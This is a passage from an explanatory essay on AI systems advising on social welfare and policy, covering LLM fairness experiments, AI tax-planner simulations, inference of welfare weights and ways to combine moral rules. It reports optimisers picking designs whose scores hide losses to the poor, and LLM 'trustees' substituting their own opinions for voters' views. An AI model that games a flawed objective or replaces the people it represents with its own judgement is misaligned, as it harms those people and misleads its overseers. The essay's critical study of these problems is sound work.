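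Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. In the disaster scenario, all four were approximately utilitarian when the search began at p = 1, but they tended to look more egalitarian when it began at infinity. A model applying a stable rule would have produced the same result from either starting point. The researchers suspect that the models went along with whatever view the first questions seemed to suggest. This kind of search also cannot recover from an early mistake, because it never returns to a range it has ruled out.

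Models' choices about risk are similarly unstable. A July 2026 paper summarised by Economist Writing Every Day estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from their investment choices. All were risk-averse, but the estimates changed with the prompt. If a model has no fixed p, even a precise estimate from one set of questions may not predict its answers to another.

### Why the tests disagree

The tests differ greatly in how much equality reduces the total benefit. It doesn't reduce the total in the dictator game, and it reduces it by 5 units out of 140 in the problem with Ann, Bob and Cara. In Shi and colleagues' task, the fairness rule's return is about two-thirds lower than the efficiency rule's. So a model with one consistent rule could split a pot equally and still give most of the work to the best workers. The tests also equalise different things, and a person can have the same number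 of tasks as everyone else but get much less out of them.

The tests also differ in whether the model has a stake in the result. Shi and colleagues' models had none, while most of Cook and colleagues' prompts gave the model a share of the money. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) also made the model one of the recipients, and its results make the generosity in the dictator game look less general. Four pirates, one of them the model, divide ten items, and the model can sometimes swap bundles with another pirate. When a swap would benefit both sides, the models took it more than 80% of the time, compared with less than half the time for people. A substantial share of people also accepted swaps that left them worse off but helped the other pirate, which most of the models never did.

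Han and colleagues asked models the same questions they had asked 150 people, to compare the effect of wording. GPT-5.6-Terra was much stricter than people when asked whether its share was acceptable, saying yes 30% of the time compared with 73% for people. When the question was whether to keep the share or swap it, the model was about as strict as people, who kept it 31% of the time compared with the model's 26%.

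The wording also changed the written reasoning of the three models that Han and colleagues examined, which were DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek model and Phi-4. When asked about a swap, the models mostly focused on their own gain, unless the division was already free of envy. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they compared it with an equal fraction of the total or with what others had. An official who asks whether a policy is acceptable to the poorest, rather than which policy is best, may therefore get an answer based on a different standard.

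### Newer models and questions closer to policy

Most of the models in these studies are now out of date. Most of the evidence on dividing goods comes from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024. Shi and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest model in any of the tests described here is GPT-5.6-Terra, and none of the tests covers the strongest models of December 2026. Newer models will probably make fewer arithmetical mistakes, which should make their choices better evidence of how they weigh total benefit against equality. But they won't necessarily choose as people do. GPT-5.6-Terra matched individual people's answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4.

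In medical dilemmas, which are closer to real policy, the models lean towards equal treatment. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) gave 11 models choices that set four principles of medical ethics against one another. Justice ranked first for every model, with win rates between 57% and 70%. When the models chose justice, it most often meant equal shares, and less often giving more to those in greater need. A prioritarian would object that equal shares do nothing extra for the worst off.

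*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models judge moral responsibility much as people do, but do not use those judgements when allocating scarce medical resources. Instead they follow procedural fairness, and do so more when they reason for longer. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that models favoured equality less when they had to be brief. The amount of reasoning an agency pays for could therefore affect the advice it gets, although two studies of such different tasks are weak evidence for a general pattern.

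*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four departed from the actual structure of European welfare spending in similar ways. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and routine health spending. A developer's home country did not reliably predict how its model would divide the money.

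Existing budgets may be wrong, so advice that departs from them isn't necessarily bad. But if the explanation is correct, the models weighted topics by how much people write about them rather than weighting people by how badly off they are. Pensioners could then lose out even though no welfare function ranked their claims lower.

A budget exercise can't distinguish between these possibilities unless it also includes how much each group would gain or lose. It would be better for researchers to give a model figures like those for the road, the school and the clinic, then ask for a recommendation without naming a rule. They could then change the poorest group's loss, the order of the projects and the opening question one at a time. If the recommendation changed with the loss but not with the order or the opening question, that would be good evidence that the model was applying a stable rule.

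## What happens when an AI system maximises a stated welfare function

A government could write down a social welfare function and have an AI system search for the policy that scores highest, instead of relying on the system's unstated preferences. Besides the function, the system needs a set of policies to search and a model of how people would respond to each. Researchers have mostly tried this with income tax, because a tax schedule is just a list of rates and economists already have formulas for good ones.

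### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated workers and a tax planner together using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to higher scores become more likely. Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Each worker's score rises with income after tax and falls with labour. The planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and every worker gets an equal share of the revenue.

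Training is unstable because the best tax and the best way to work depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise first without taxes, then with nearly random tax rates, before letting the planner optimise.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021 preprint) gave its planner one of two objectives. The first multiplies productivity, which is total income, by equality, defined for N workers as 1 − N/(N − 1) × the Gini coefficient. With three workers, the product equals twice the lowest income plus the middle income, so the objective weights incomes by rank and gives the highest income zero weight.

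The second objective averages the workers' utilities, weighting each in inverse proportion to the worker's income. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, but the utilitarian sum weights everyone's utility equally. We can apply both objectives to the region, taking utility to be the logarithm of income in thousands.

| | Equality times productivity | Income-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 60 | 2.70 |
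| Road | 56 | 2.45 |
| School | 74 | 2.57 |
| Clinic | 65 | 2.89 |

A planner maximising the first objective would choose the school, while one maximising the second would choose the clinic and rank the school below doing nothing. Maximising the second objective could also lead a planner to reject a Pareto improvement. If the richest group's income doubled and nobody else's changed, the score would fall from 2.70 to 2.66, because the richest group's high utility would get a smaller weight in the average.

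Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same rates. In the main simulation, the planner outperformed the formula.

| Workers | Gain in equality times productivity | Gain in income-weighted utility |
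|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

The ranking of existing tax systems also depended on the objective. Saez's formula always beat a simplified US tax schedule on income-weighted utility, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the planner chose lower rates overall when it maximised equality times productivity.

Some of the planner's advantage came from effects that Saez's formula ignores. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the workers who gathered them earned less. High earners also learned to concentrate their income in some years, so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. A standard estimate of how strongly earnings responded to tax gave 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of about 3.

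*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the result suggestive rather than decisive, partly because the ranking depends on the welfare function. It also describes a later simulation with 1,000 households, in which a learned tax policy produced 19 times the GDP per person of the 2022 US tax schedule. No plausible change to income tax could raise GDP that much in a real country, so the figure is better evidence that the simulation is flawed than that the tax is good.

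### Planners built from language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for both the planner and up to 100 workers. Each worker has a short biography and a skill level based on US census data, and chooses how many hours to work. The planner reads a record of past results and proposes new tax rates, changing each by at most 20 percentage points a year. It tries to maximise the sum, across workers, of utility divided by income before tax.

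With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher than the current US rates, and a schedule tuned by a method based on Saez's work scored 114% higher. The Saez schedules scored higher than the planner's in both of the main comparisons, although the paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez. The comparisons somewhat favoured the Saez schedules, because the researchers found them by adjusting the planner's own solution.

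A more serious problem is that the objective, taken literally, can rise when poor people earn less. With logarithmic utility, the road scores 0.381, doing nothing 0.354, the school 0.348 and the clinic 0.330. The road scores highest because it cuts the poorest group's income from 10 to 8 thousand, which lowers their utility by about a tenth but raises their weight by a quarter. The AI Economist avoids this fault by making the weights add up to 1. Karten and colleagues' planner does not seem to have raised its score this way, since the distribution of earnings before tax stayed stable. Still, a 93% gain in this score does not mean that well-being rose by 93%.

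*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. A language model decided how much each household worked and spent, and another set the tax rates. The researchers scored the results by equality times productivity, measured with households' wealth, and compared them with results under Saez's formula, the US tax schedule and no tax. The tax-setting model scored about the same as Saez's formula and the US schedule for the first 40 months and higher than all three alternatives from about month 80, with equality mostly between 0.6 and 0.75. Inflation was about 8%, higher than under Saez's formula.

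But Wang and colleagues never told this planner to maximise their score. In the prompt, they reported recent equality and productivity, then asked for the rates the planner considered best for society. The experiment therefore tests whether a model's own judgement happens to score well, not how well the model pursues a stated function.

The two simulations also gave opposite results for the effect of taxes on productivity. Having no taxes always gave the highest productivity in the AI Economist, but in TaxAgent it gave the lowest, along with unemployment above 10%. The two studies measure productivity differently, but a government would expect taxes to reduce output if it relied on the AI Economist and to raise output if it relied on TaxAgent.

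### From simulated workers to real people

A simulation can show that a formula fails when people trade with one another or shift income between years. It can also reveal a loophole before a government enacts the policy. Recommending actual tax rates is much harder, because the simulated people have to respond roughly as real ones would. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, likewise declines to endorse its learned policies for real use.

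Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, note that the original AI Economist plan taxed every income level at more than 50%, with rates up to 80% on lower incomes. They think it would be hard to win political support for it. They also explain that models trained to imitate people's past behaviour can fail under a new policy, because the training data comes only from people living under the old rules. Such models can fail to predict sudden shifts, such as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one.

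The best evidence that simulations can help comes from an economic game. Four players, some with more money than others, decided how much to pay into a common fund. The fund then grew, and a planner decided how to divide it among them. Researchers trained simulated players on records of human play, then trained an AI planner to win the simulated players' votes. New human players preferred its rule to several standard ones and to the choices of human planners. The researchers needed data from real players and a test on new ones, and a finance ministry can't easily run the same test on a national tax system.

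### Learning the function from past decisions

If officials can't state a welfare function, a system could try to infer one from their decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) works out how much data this takes for the power means, a family of functions in which a lower exponent p gives more weight to the worse off. For each past decision, the system needs every affected person's utility under each option. It also needs either a welfare score for each option or a record of which of two options the official preferred.

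Given enough independent examples, the learned function will predict new choices of the same kind almost as well as the best power mean could. With pairwise choices, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the population if everyone's weight is known, and slightly faster than the population if the system must also learn the weights. If officials make random mistakes in 10% of the recorded choices, the system needs about 1.6 times as many examples, and if they make them in 40%, it needs 25 times as many.

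Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with estimated utilities for 18 people involved in a food charity. They generated the decisions from functions they had chosen, then checked whether the method could recover those functions. The test therefore shows that the method works when a decision-maker follows a power mean, but it doesn't show that any official does.

The guarantee covers how well the function predicts decisions, which may themselves have been bad. Suppose a minister chose the road over the school. If we apply power means to the region's incomes, that choice implies a p above about 0.88, which means very little concern for the poor. But the minister's briefing may have left out the 2 thousand that the road takes from the poorest. With that loss omitted, even a minister with a p of −1, who cares a great deal about the poor, would choose the road.

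A system that learned from the correct figures would treat the minister's ignorance of the losses as indifference to them, and would recommend more projects that hurt the poor. A system that learned from the briefing might infer the minister's values correctly, but if later briefings had the same gap, it would apply those values to figures that still omitted the losses, and so repeat the neglect. The first official count of people displaced by the Sardar Sarovar dam missed most of them, so records of such decisions could easily cause both errors.

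Real decisions can also seem to favour a group while giving its welfare a lower weight. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families. The programme ranked indigenous households above otherwise similar ones, but indigenous households also gained more from the money. After accounting for this, the researchers found that the ranking implied a weight on indigenous households' welfare 11.7% lower than on other households'. Equal weights would have given indigenous households much higher priority.

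An AI system that imitated the ranking would preserve that lower weight. Björkegren and colleagues use their method to expose such weights so that officials can correct them, which is much safer. However, the method treats any outcome the analyst leaves out as one the policy did not value.

### Choosing among three options and searching thousands

A welfare function that works well for ranking three familiar projects can fail when a system searches for the option with the highest score. Suppose the system tries thousands of designs for the region and finds one with a larger clinic, paid for partly by closing bus routes. According to its model, each person gains 4 thousand in the poorest group, gains 2 thousand in the middle group, and loses 2 thousand in the richest group. The model assumes everyone keeps their job, but many of the poorest need the buses to get to work, and their lost earnings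 average 6 thousand per person. The table shows the change in the utilitarian sum, with log income as well-being.

| | Measured change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Road | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| School | +0.231 | +0.231 |
| Clinic | +0.194 | +0.194 |
| Larger clinic, fewer buses | +0.373 | −0.187 |

The option that ranks first on the measured figures ranks last on the true ones. Giving more weight to the worse off does not correct this, because the function can only give extra weight to losses that appear in the data. A prioritarian function with γ = 1 also puts the larger clinic first on the measured figures (+0.147) and last on the true ones (−0.091).

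A wide search makes this kind of mistake much more likely. Suppose one design in 1,000 has a hidden loss large enough to make it score higher than every sound design. A random shortlist of three has a 0.3% chance of including such a design. A search of 1,000 designs has a 63% chance, and a search of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. The system will then choose it because it has the highest score. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as comparing billions of economic designs.

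Wrong assumptions about how people respond have the same effect. The simulated workers in The AI Economist can shift income between years, but they can't hide it from the planner. If real people would hide income when rates were high, the simulation would make high rates look better than they are, and a planner would tend to choose them. A more capable planner would find better policies if the simulation were accurate, but it would also be more likely to find any errors that make bad policies score well.

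A wide search can help if errors are modest and no larger for unusual options than for ordinary ones. The best-looking of 1,000 options will then usually be better than the best-looking of three. For example, if true values and errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the true value of the best-looking of 1,000 will on average be nearly four times as far above the mean as that of the best-looking of three, although half of its apparent advantage will be error. The danger comes from rare, large errors, which are most likely among options unlike anything a government has tried.

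### Bounds, audits and shortlists

Defenders of automated search can reply that governments don't have to enact whatever scores highest. They can limit the search to policies similar to those they have data on, have people check the results, or ask the system to rank only options that officials have drawn up. These measures would deal with much of the problem. Officials who know the region might never propose closing the bus service, and if a system did propose it, a rule against cutting existing services without a separate review would catch it.

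Karten and colleagues' cap of 20 percentage points a year prevents sudden jumps, but a tax rate could still go from zero to 100% in five years. A tighter limit on the total change would be safer, though it might exclude some real improvements, since the AI Economist's best tax schedules often looked quite different from existing ones.

Audits work best after a narrow search. Suppose a search of 10,000 designs turns up ten with large hidden losses, and an audit has a 90% chance of catching each one. If the checks are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one flawed design gets through, and it will probably be ranked first. If the search had turned up only one flawed design, the chance of missing it would be 10%. The auditors also need information from outside the model, for example from bus passengers, because checking the system's arithmetic would not reveal a loss that the system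 never recorded.

Shortlists drawn up by people can repeat the neglect in past decisions, because officials who overlook a group rarely propose options that help it. A government could let the system search widely for options, then have people who know the affected groups choose a few and estimate their effects again with fresh data. The welfare function would then rank only those few, using the new estimates instead of the original scores.

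## Who should choose the rule and how an adviser should report

When an AI system ranks a shortlist of policies, someone has chosen the rule it applies, even if only by accepting the default. The developer, the elected government or the public could make that choice. Alternatively, the adviser could show how each policy fares under several rules instead of ranking them by one.

It matters who chooses the rule, because a person who already favours a project can usually find a respectable rule that supports it. In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), the economist Charles Manski warns that economists sometimes pick a welfare function to justify a policy they favour, then present their advocacy as science. This would be easy with the road, the school and the clinic, because the money total, the utilitarian sum and the prioritarian function each rank a different project first.

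### The developer fixes one function

A developer could build one welfare function into its system and test it on thousands of cases before release. Every department would then get advice on the same basis, and no official could adjust the function to rescue a favoured project.

But developers are not elected. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) object to developers simply encoding their own moral beliefs in technology that affects a whole society, although the team worked largely at the AI company DeepMind. Kasy (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of AI* that if companies mainly pursue profit, their ethical commitments will last only as long as they are compatible with it. Kasy wants the people a system affects to control its objective, along with the data and computing power behind it.

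### The elected government sets the function

Ministers answer to voters, and they can publish a function before they know which projects it will favour. Paul Samuelson likewise thought that society, not the economist, should supply the values. But governments seldom specify these values clearly enough. Manski points out that the US Constitution lists promoting "the general Welfare" among its purposes, but neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has made clear what that means. An AI system given the same instruction would have to guess what counts as welfare and how to weigh one person's against another's.

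Governments also express values through the objectives they set. HM Treasury tells analysts to drop any option that fails to meet a proposal's objectives before they compare costs and benefits in detail. If ministers set the aim of raising the incomes of the poorest, analysts drop the road and the school, but if the aim is to raise the region's total income, they keep all three projects.

A majority can still choose a function that neglects a minority, and a new government can discard the old function, as the American government did with its equity weights in 2025. Kasy thinks national elections are too blunt and wants decisions made at many levels of society, with a special say for those most affected. This is attractive for a dam that would flood a village, but it helps less with the road, because the richest group has 20 thousand per person at stake and could claim a special say too.

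### The public chooses

Researchers can ask people how they would weigh gains and losses. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants chose between harming one person heavily and spreading a larger total harm across a group. They chose to spread the harm in 59% of trials. Many people will evidently accept more total harm to avoid concentrating it on one person, but 59% is too small a majority to settle which rule an adviser should use.

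People who know their own position may also choose the rule that benefits them. Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to prevent this by having people choose principles without knowing their place in society. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel proposed using the veil to choose principles for AI, and expected people behind it to favour egalitarian or prioritarian ones.

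Weidinger and colleagues tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus alongside three other players and an AI assistant, and some players had much denser fields than others. Participants chose the assistant's principle, which was either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the densest fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

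In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high among people who did not know their field as among people who did. In the second study, the researchers later offered people a new field in which their original principle would cost them money. Of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged without knowing their field, 66% kept to that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field.

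The fifth study replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and the veil then had no significant effect. The experiments also offered just two principles, and the one that maximised the total measured it in trees rather than well-being. If an extra tree matters less to someone who already has many, a utilitarian might help the disadvantaged too. Participants could choose the equivalent of the road or the clinic, but not the school. The results are evidence against unweighted money totals, but they can't show whether the utilitarian sum or a prioritarian function is better.

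The favourite principle changes when the list of options is longer. In an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of five students had to agree on one of four principles behind a veil of ignorance. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated it with groups of AI agents in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, varying the underlying models and the language in which they described the agents.

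| Groups | Highest minimum income | Highest average | Highest average with a floor | Highest average with a limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 student groups | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| 33 AI groups, main test | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| 33 AI groups, US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| 33 AI groups, Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, in Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

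Most student groups wanted the highest average income as long as nobody fell below a guaranteed minimum. A public that agreed on this rule would still have to set the minimum. In the region, the rule selects the road if the minimum is 8 thousand, the school if it is 9 thousand, and the clinic if it is 10 thousand.

The AI groups are a poor substitute for the public. Changing the models more than tripled the number of groups that put the worst off first, so a government that switched AI suppliers could change its welfare function without noticing. Deck and colleagues also warn that researchers could adjust the design until they get the result they want, the same worry Manski raised in a different setting.

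AI systems could also represent people one at a time. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in *From Delegates to Trustees*, using 100 fictional American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much each person would gain from either result in the short and long term, and voted accordingly.

On contested issues, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own opinion. The share of votes matching that opinion rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, trustees moved closer to the experts. But the models already agreed with the experts on those subjects, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the trustees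 were following the evidence or the models' opinions.

People disagree about how much weight a poor person's gain should get, so a trustee would probably replace the public's answer with its own. The gap between delegates and trustees was also widest for Republican and low-income voters. It seems safer for an AI adviser to act as a delegate on values and use its own judgement only on facts, such as how much a road will harm the people beside it.

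### The adviser shows several rules

An adviser can also leave the weighing to others. Manski quotes Samuelson's view that economists may properly "examine the consequences of various value judgments", including judgments they reject. A minister who compares the results can tell which disagreements are about values and which are about forecasts.

British guidance partly takes this approach. The 2026 Green Book says that no single summary metric can settle whether an option is value for money. Decision makers also have to consider the objectives, effects that analysts cannot value in money, the public finances, risk, and who gains and loses. They should not reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold. HM Treasury's 2025 review had found that officials still relied too heavily on those ratios. But the Green Book also tells analysts to name a preferred option,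 so a table of rules with no recommendation would not satisfy it.

Someone must also decide which welfare functions go in the table. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing a method of analysing policy documents, and there may be none for choosing welfare functions either. Their automated pipeline produced 57 overlapping themes, which they reduced to nine using criteria they had written themselves. Different criteria could have led to different themes. They recommend that an accountable officer in each department sign off on the method, and the same officer could sign off on the list of welfare functions.

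### Combining rules under moral uncertainty

A minister who is unsure which rule is right may still want one answer. William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend a method for reaching one in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018). An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours it. The minister assigns each theory a probability. For each option, the minister multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by that theory's probability and adds up the results. The minister then chooses the option with the highest total.

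The method requires a common scale, so that a unit of choiceworthiness means the same under every theory. The table shows what can go wrong without one when a minister gives equal probability to the utilitarian sum and a prioritarian function with γ = 1.

| | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 0.231 | 0.194 |
| Prioritarian score | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Average | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| Average after halving the prioritarian scores | 0.126 | 0.117 |

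Halving every prioritarian score does not change how that theory ranks policies, but it moves the school ahead of the clinic in the combined ranking. The problem is worse if the minister adds the money total, because its scores are much larger. If the minister measures it in thousands, gives it a probability of 10% and splits the remaining 90% equally between the other two theories, the road wins, even though both of those theories rank the road below doing nothing.

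One way to build a common scale is to assume that the utilitarian and the prioritarian agree about the value of a small gain in well-being for someone in the middle group. The clinic is then the better choice if prioritarianism has a probability above about 20%. This threshold is 29% if they agree about the poorest group instead, and 15% if they agree about the richest. The choice of group doesn't follow from either theory, but a minister who thinks prioritarianism is at least 30% likely to be right would choose the clinic in all three cases.

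The moral parliament does not need a common scale. Bostrom (2009) introduced it as a metaphor that he and Ord thought roughly right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour a version in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small group of delegates has something to bargain with.

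Suppose 40% of the delegates support the money total and vote for the road, 35% support the utilitarian sum and vote for the school, and 25% support the prioritarian function and vote for the clinic. The utilitarians then propose that each person in the middle group pay 2 thousand to someone in the poorest group if the school goes ahead. The prioritarians now prefer the school to the clinic, so the amended school gets 60% of the votes and wins under majority rule. Newberry and Ord's rule chooses by lottery, so the road would still have a 40% chance, and few ministers would want to defend a lottery to Parliament.

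Both methods also need someone to supply the probabilities. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* distinguishes a person's own moral uncertainty from moral disagreement between people. A minister who is 90% sure of utilitarianism still governs many people who reject it. If an AI system supplies the probabilities, its developer has largely chosen the function.

### Rights and equality law as limits

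Any rule that adds up gains and losses can justify a terrible harm to a few people if enough others gain. Suppose the road needs the land of ten families, and officials want to evict them without a hearing. With 1,000 people in each group, the road's money total is £18 million. Even if an analyst counts each eviction as a cost of £1 million, the ten evictions subtract only £10 million, so the road still passes.

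In 1953 the economist Clifford Hildreth suggested removing ethically unacceptable outcomes before ranking the rest, as if they were impossible. The adviser would then reject the road on that route, however high its total. An AI system that searches thousands of designs needs the same kind of limit on what it may propose, because if breaking the rule only lowers a design's score, a design that breaks it can still rank first when its other benefits are large enough.

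Limits work best when they are few and specific. Manski complains that philosophers often list several rights without saying which comes first when they conflict. An adviser with such a list could find that every option, including doing nothing, violates at least one right.

British law sets both firm limits and softer duties. HM Treasury tells analysts to check whether a proposal would breach legally binding limits on pollutants, and to include measures to prevent any breach. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to advancing equality for people with protected characteristics, such as disability, race and sex. This duty alone does not forbid a project that leaves disabled people worse off, though the law against discrimination might. Low income is not a protected characteristic, so the adviser needs to know which of these characteristics people in the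 poorest group have, as well as what they earn.

### Sample advice note: road, school or clinic

The region can afford one of three projects, and each makes someone worse off. The road costs each person in the poorest group 2 thousand of their 10 thousand income, and the school costs each of them 1 thousand. The clinic costs each person in the richest group 2 thousand of their 160 thousand income. The budget includes no compensation for these losses.

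The chief economist selected the following four rules before seeing the results.

| Rule | Order, best first | Worse than doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted money total | Road, school, clinic | None |
| Money weighted with the Treasury's exponent of 1.3 | Clinic, school, road | Road |
| Utilitarian sum, using the logarithm of income | School, clinic, road | Road |
| Prioritarian function, γ = 1 | Clinic, school, road | Road |

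All three projects pass the compensation test, which ranks them in the same order as the money total.

The choice between the school and the clinic depends mainly on η, which measures how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. The clinic ranks first if η is above about 1.1, the school if η is between about 0.1 and 1.1, and the road only if η is below about 0.1.

Forecasting errors could also change the result. The clinic ranks above the school even under the utilitarian sum if the school costs the poorest more than about 1.3 thousand each, or brings the middle group less than about 14 thousand.

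Compensation would change this advice. If each person in the middle group paid 2 thousand to someone in the poorest group, the school would leave the poorest group better off by 1 thousand and the middle group by 14 thousand. Nobody would lose, and the school would rank above the clinic under all four rules. This assumes that the whole payment reaches the poorest and that the government would arrange it only if it chose the school.

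We recommend the school if the same budget funds that payment, and the clinic if it does not. A minister who prefers the road should be ready to explain why a thousand matters as much to someone on 160 thousand as to someone on 10 thousand. Before approval, officials must confirm that the chosen project stays within legal limits and check whether disabled people or other protected groups bear an unusual share of the losses.

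### Whether a menu lets ministers pick their answer

A minister who already wanted the road could justify approving it by citing the first row of this note's table. The problem gets worse over several decisions. One minister could choose the road over the school on the money total, a second could replace the road with the clinic on the prioritarian function, and a third could replace the clinic with the school on the utilitarian sum. The next minister could then return to the road on the money total, so policy could go in a circle with a respectable reason for each change.

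Showing only one rule would pass this freedom to whoever chose the rule, who might be an analyst of the kind Manski describes or an AI company. A minister at least has to defend the choice in public, provided the public can see it.

The government can narrow the choice by publishing a default function, with its parameters, before it considers any particular project. Each note would begin with the verdict under the default, and a minister who departed from it would have to give a written reason. Britain already requires departments to publish the business cases for its largest projects within four months of Treasury approval. People can then check the reasons, but too late to influence the decision, and the requirement doesn't cover smaller projects.

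Auditors could also infer the weights behind past decisions, as researchers did for Mexico's PROGRESA. According to Kasy, such weights show whose interests have power. With the Treasury's exponent, a pound for someone in the poorest group should count about 37 times as much as a pound for someone in the richest. If ten years of decisions made sense only when the two pounds counted equally, ministers would have been using a different rule from the one they published.
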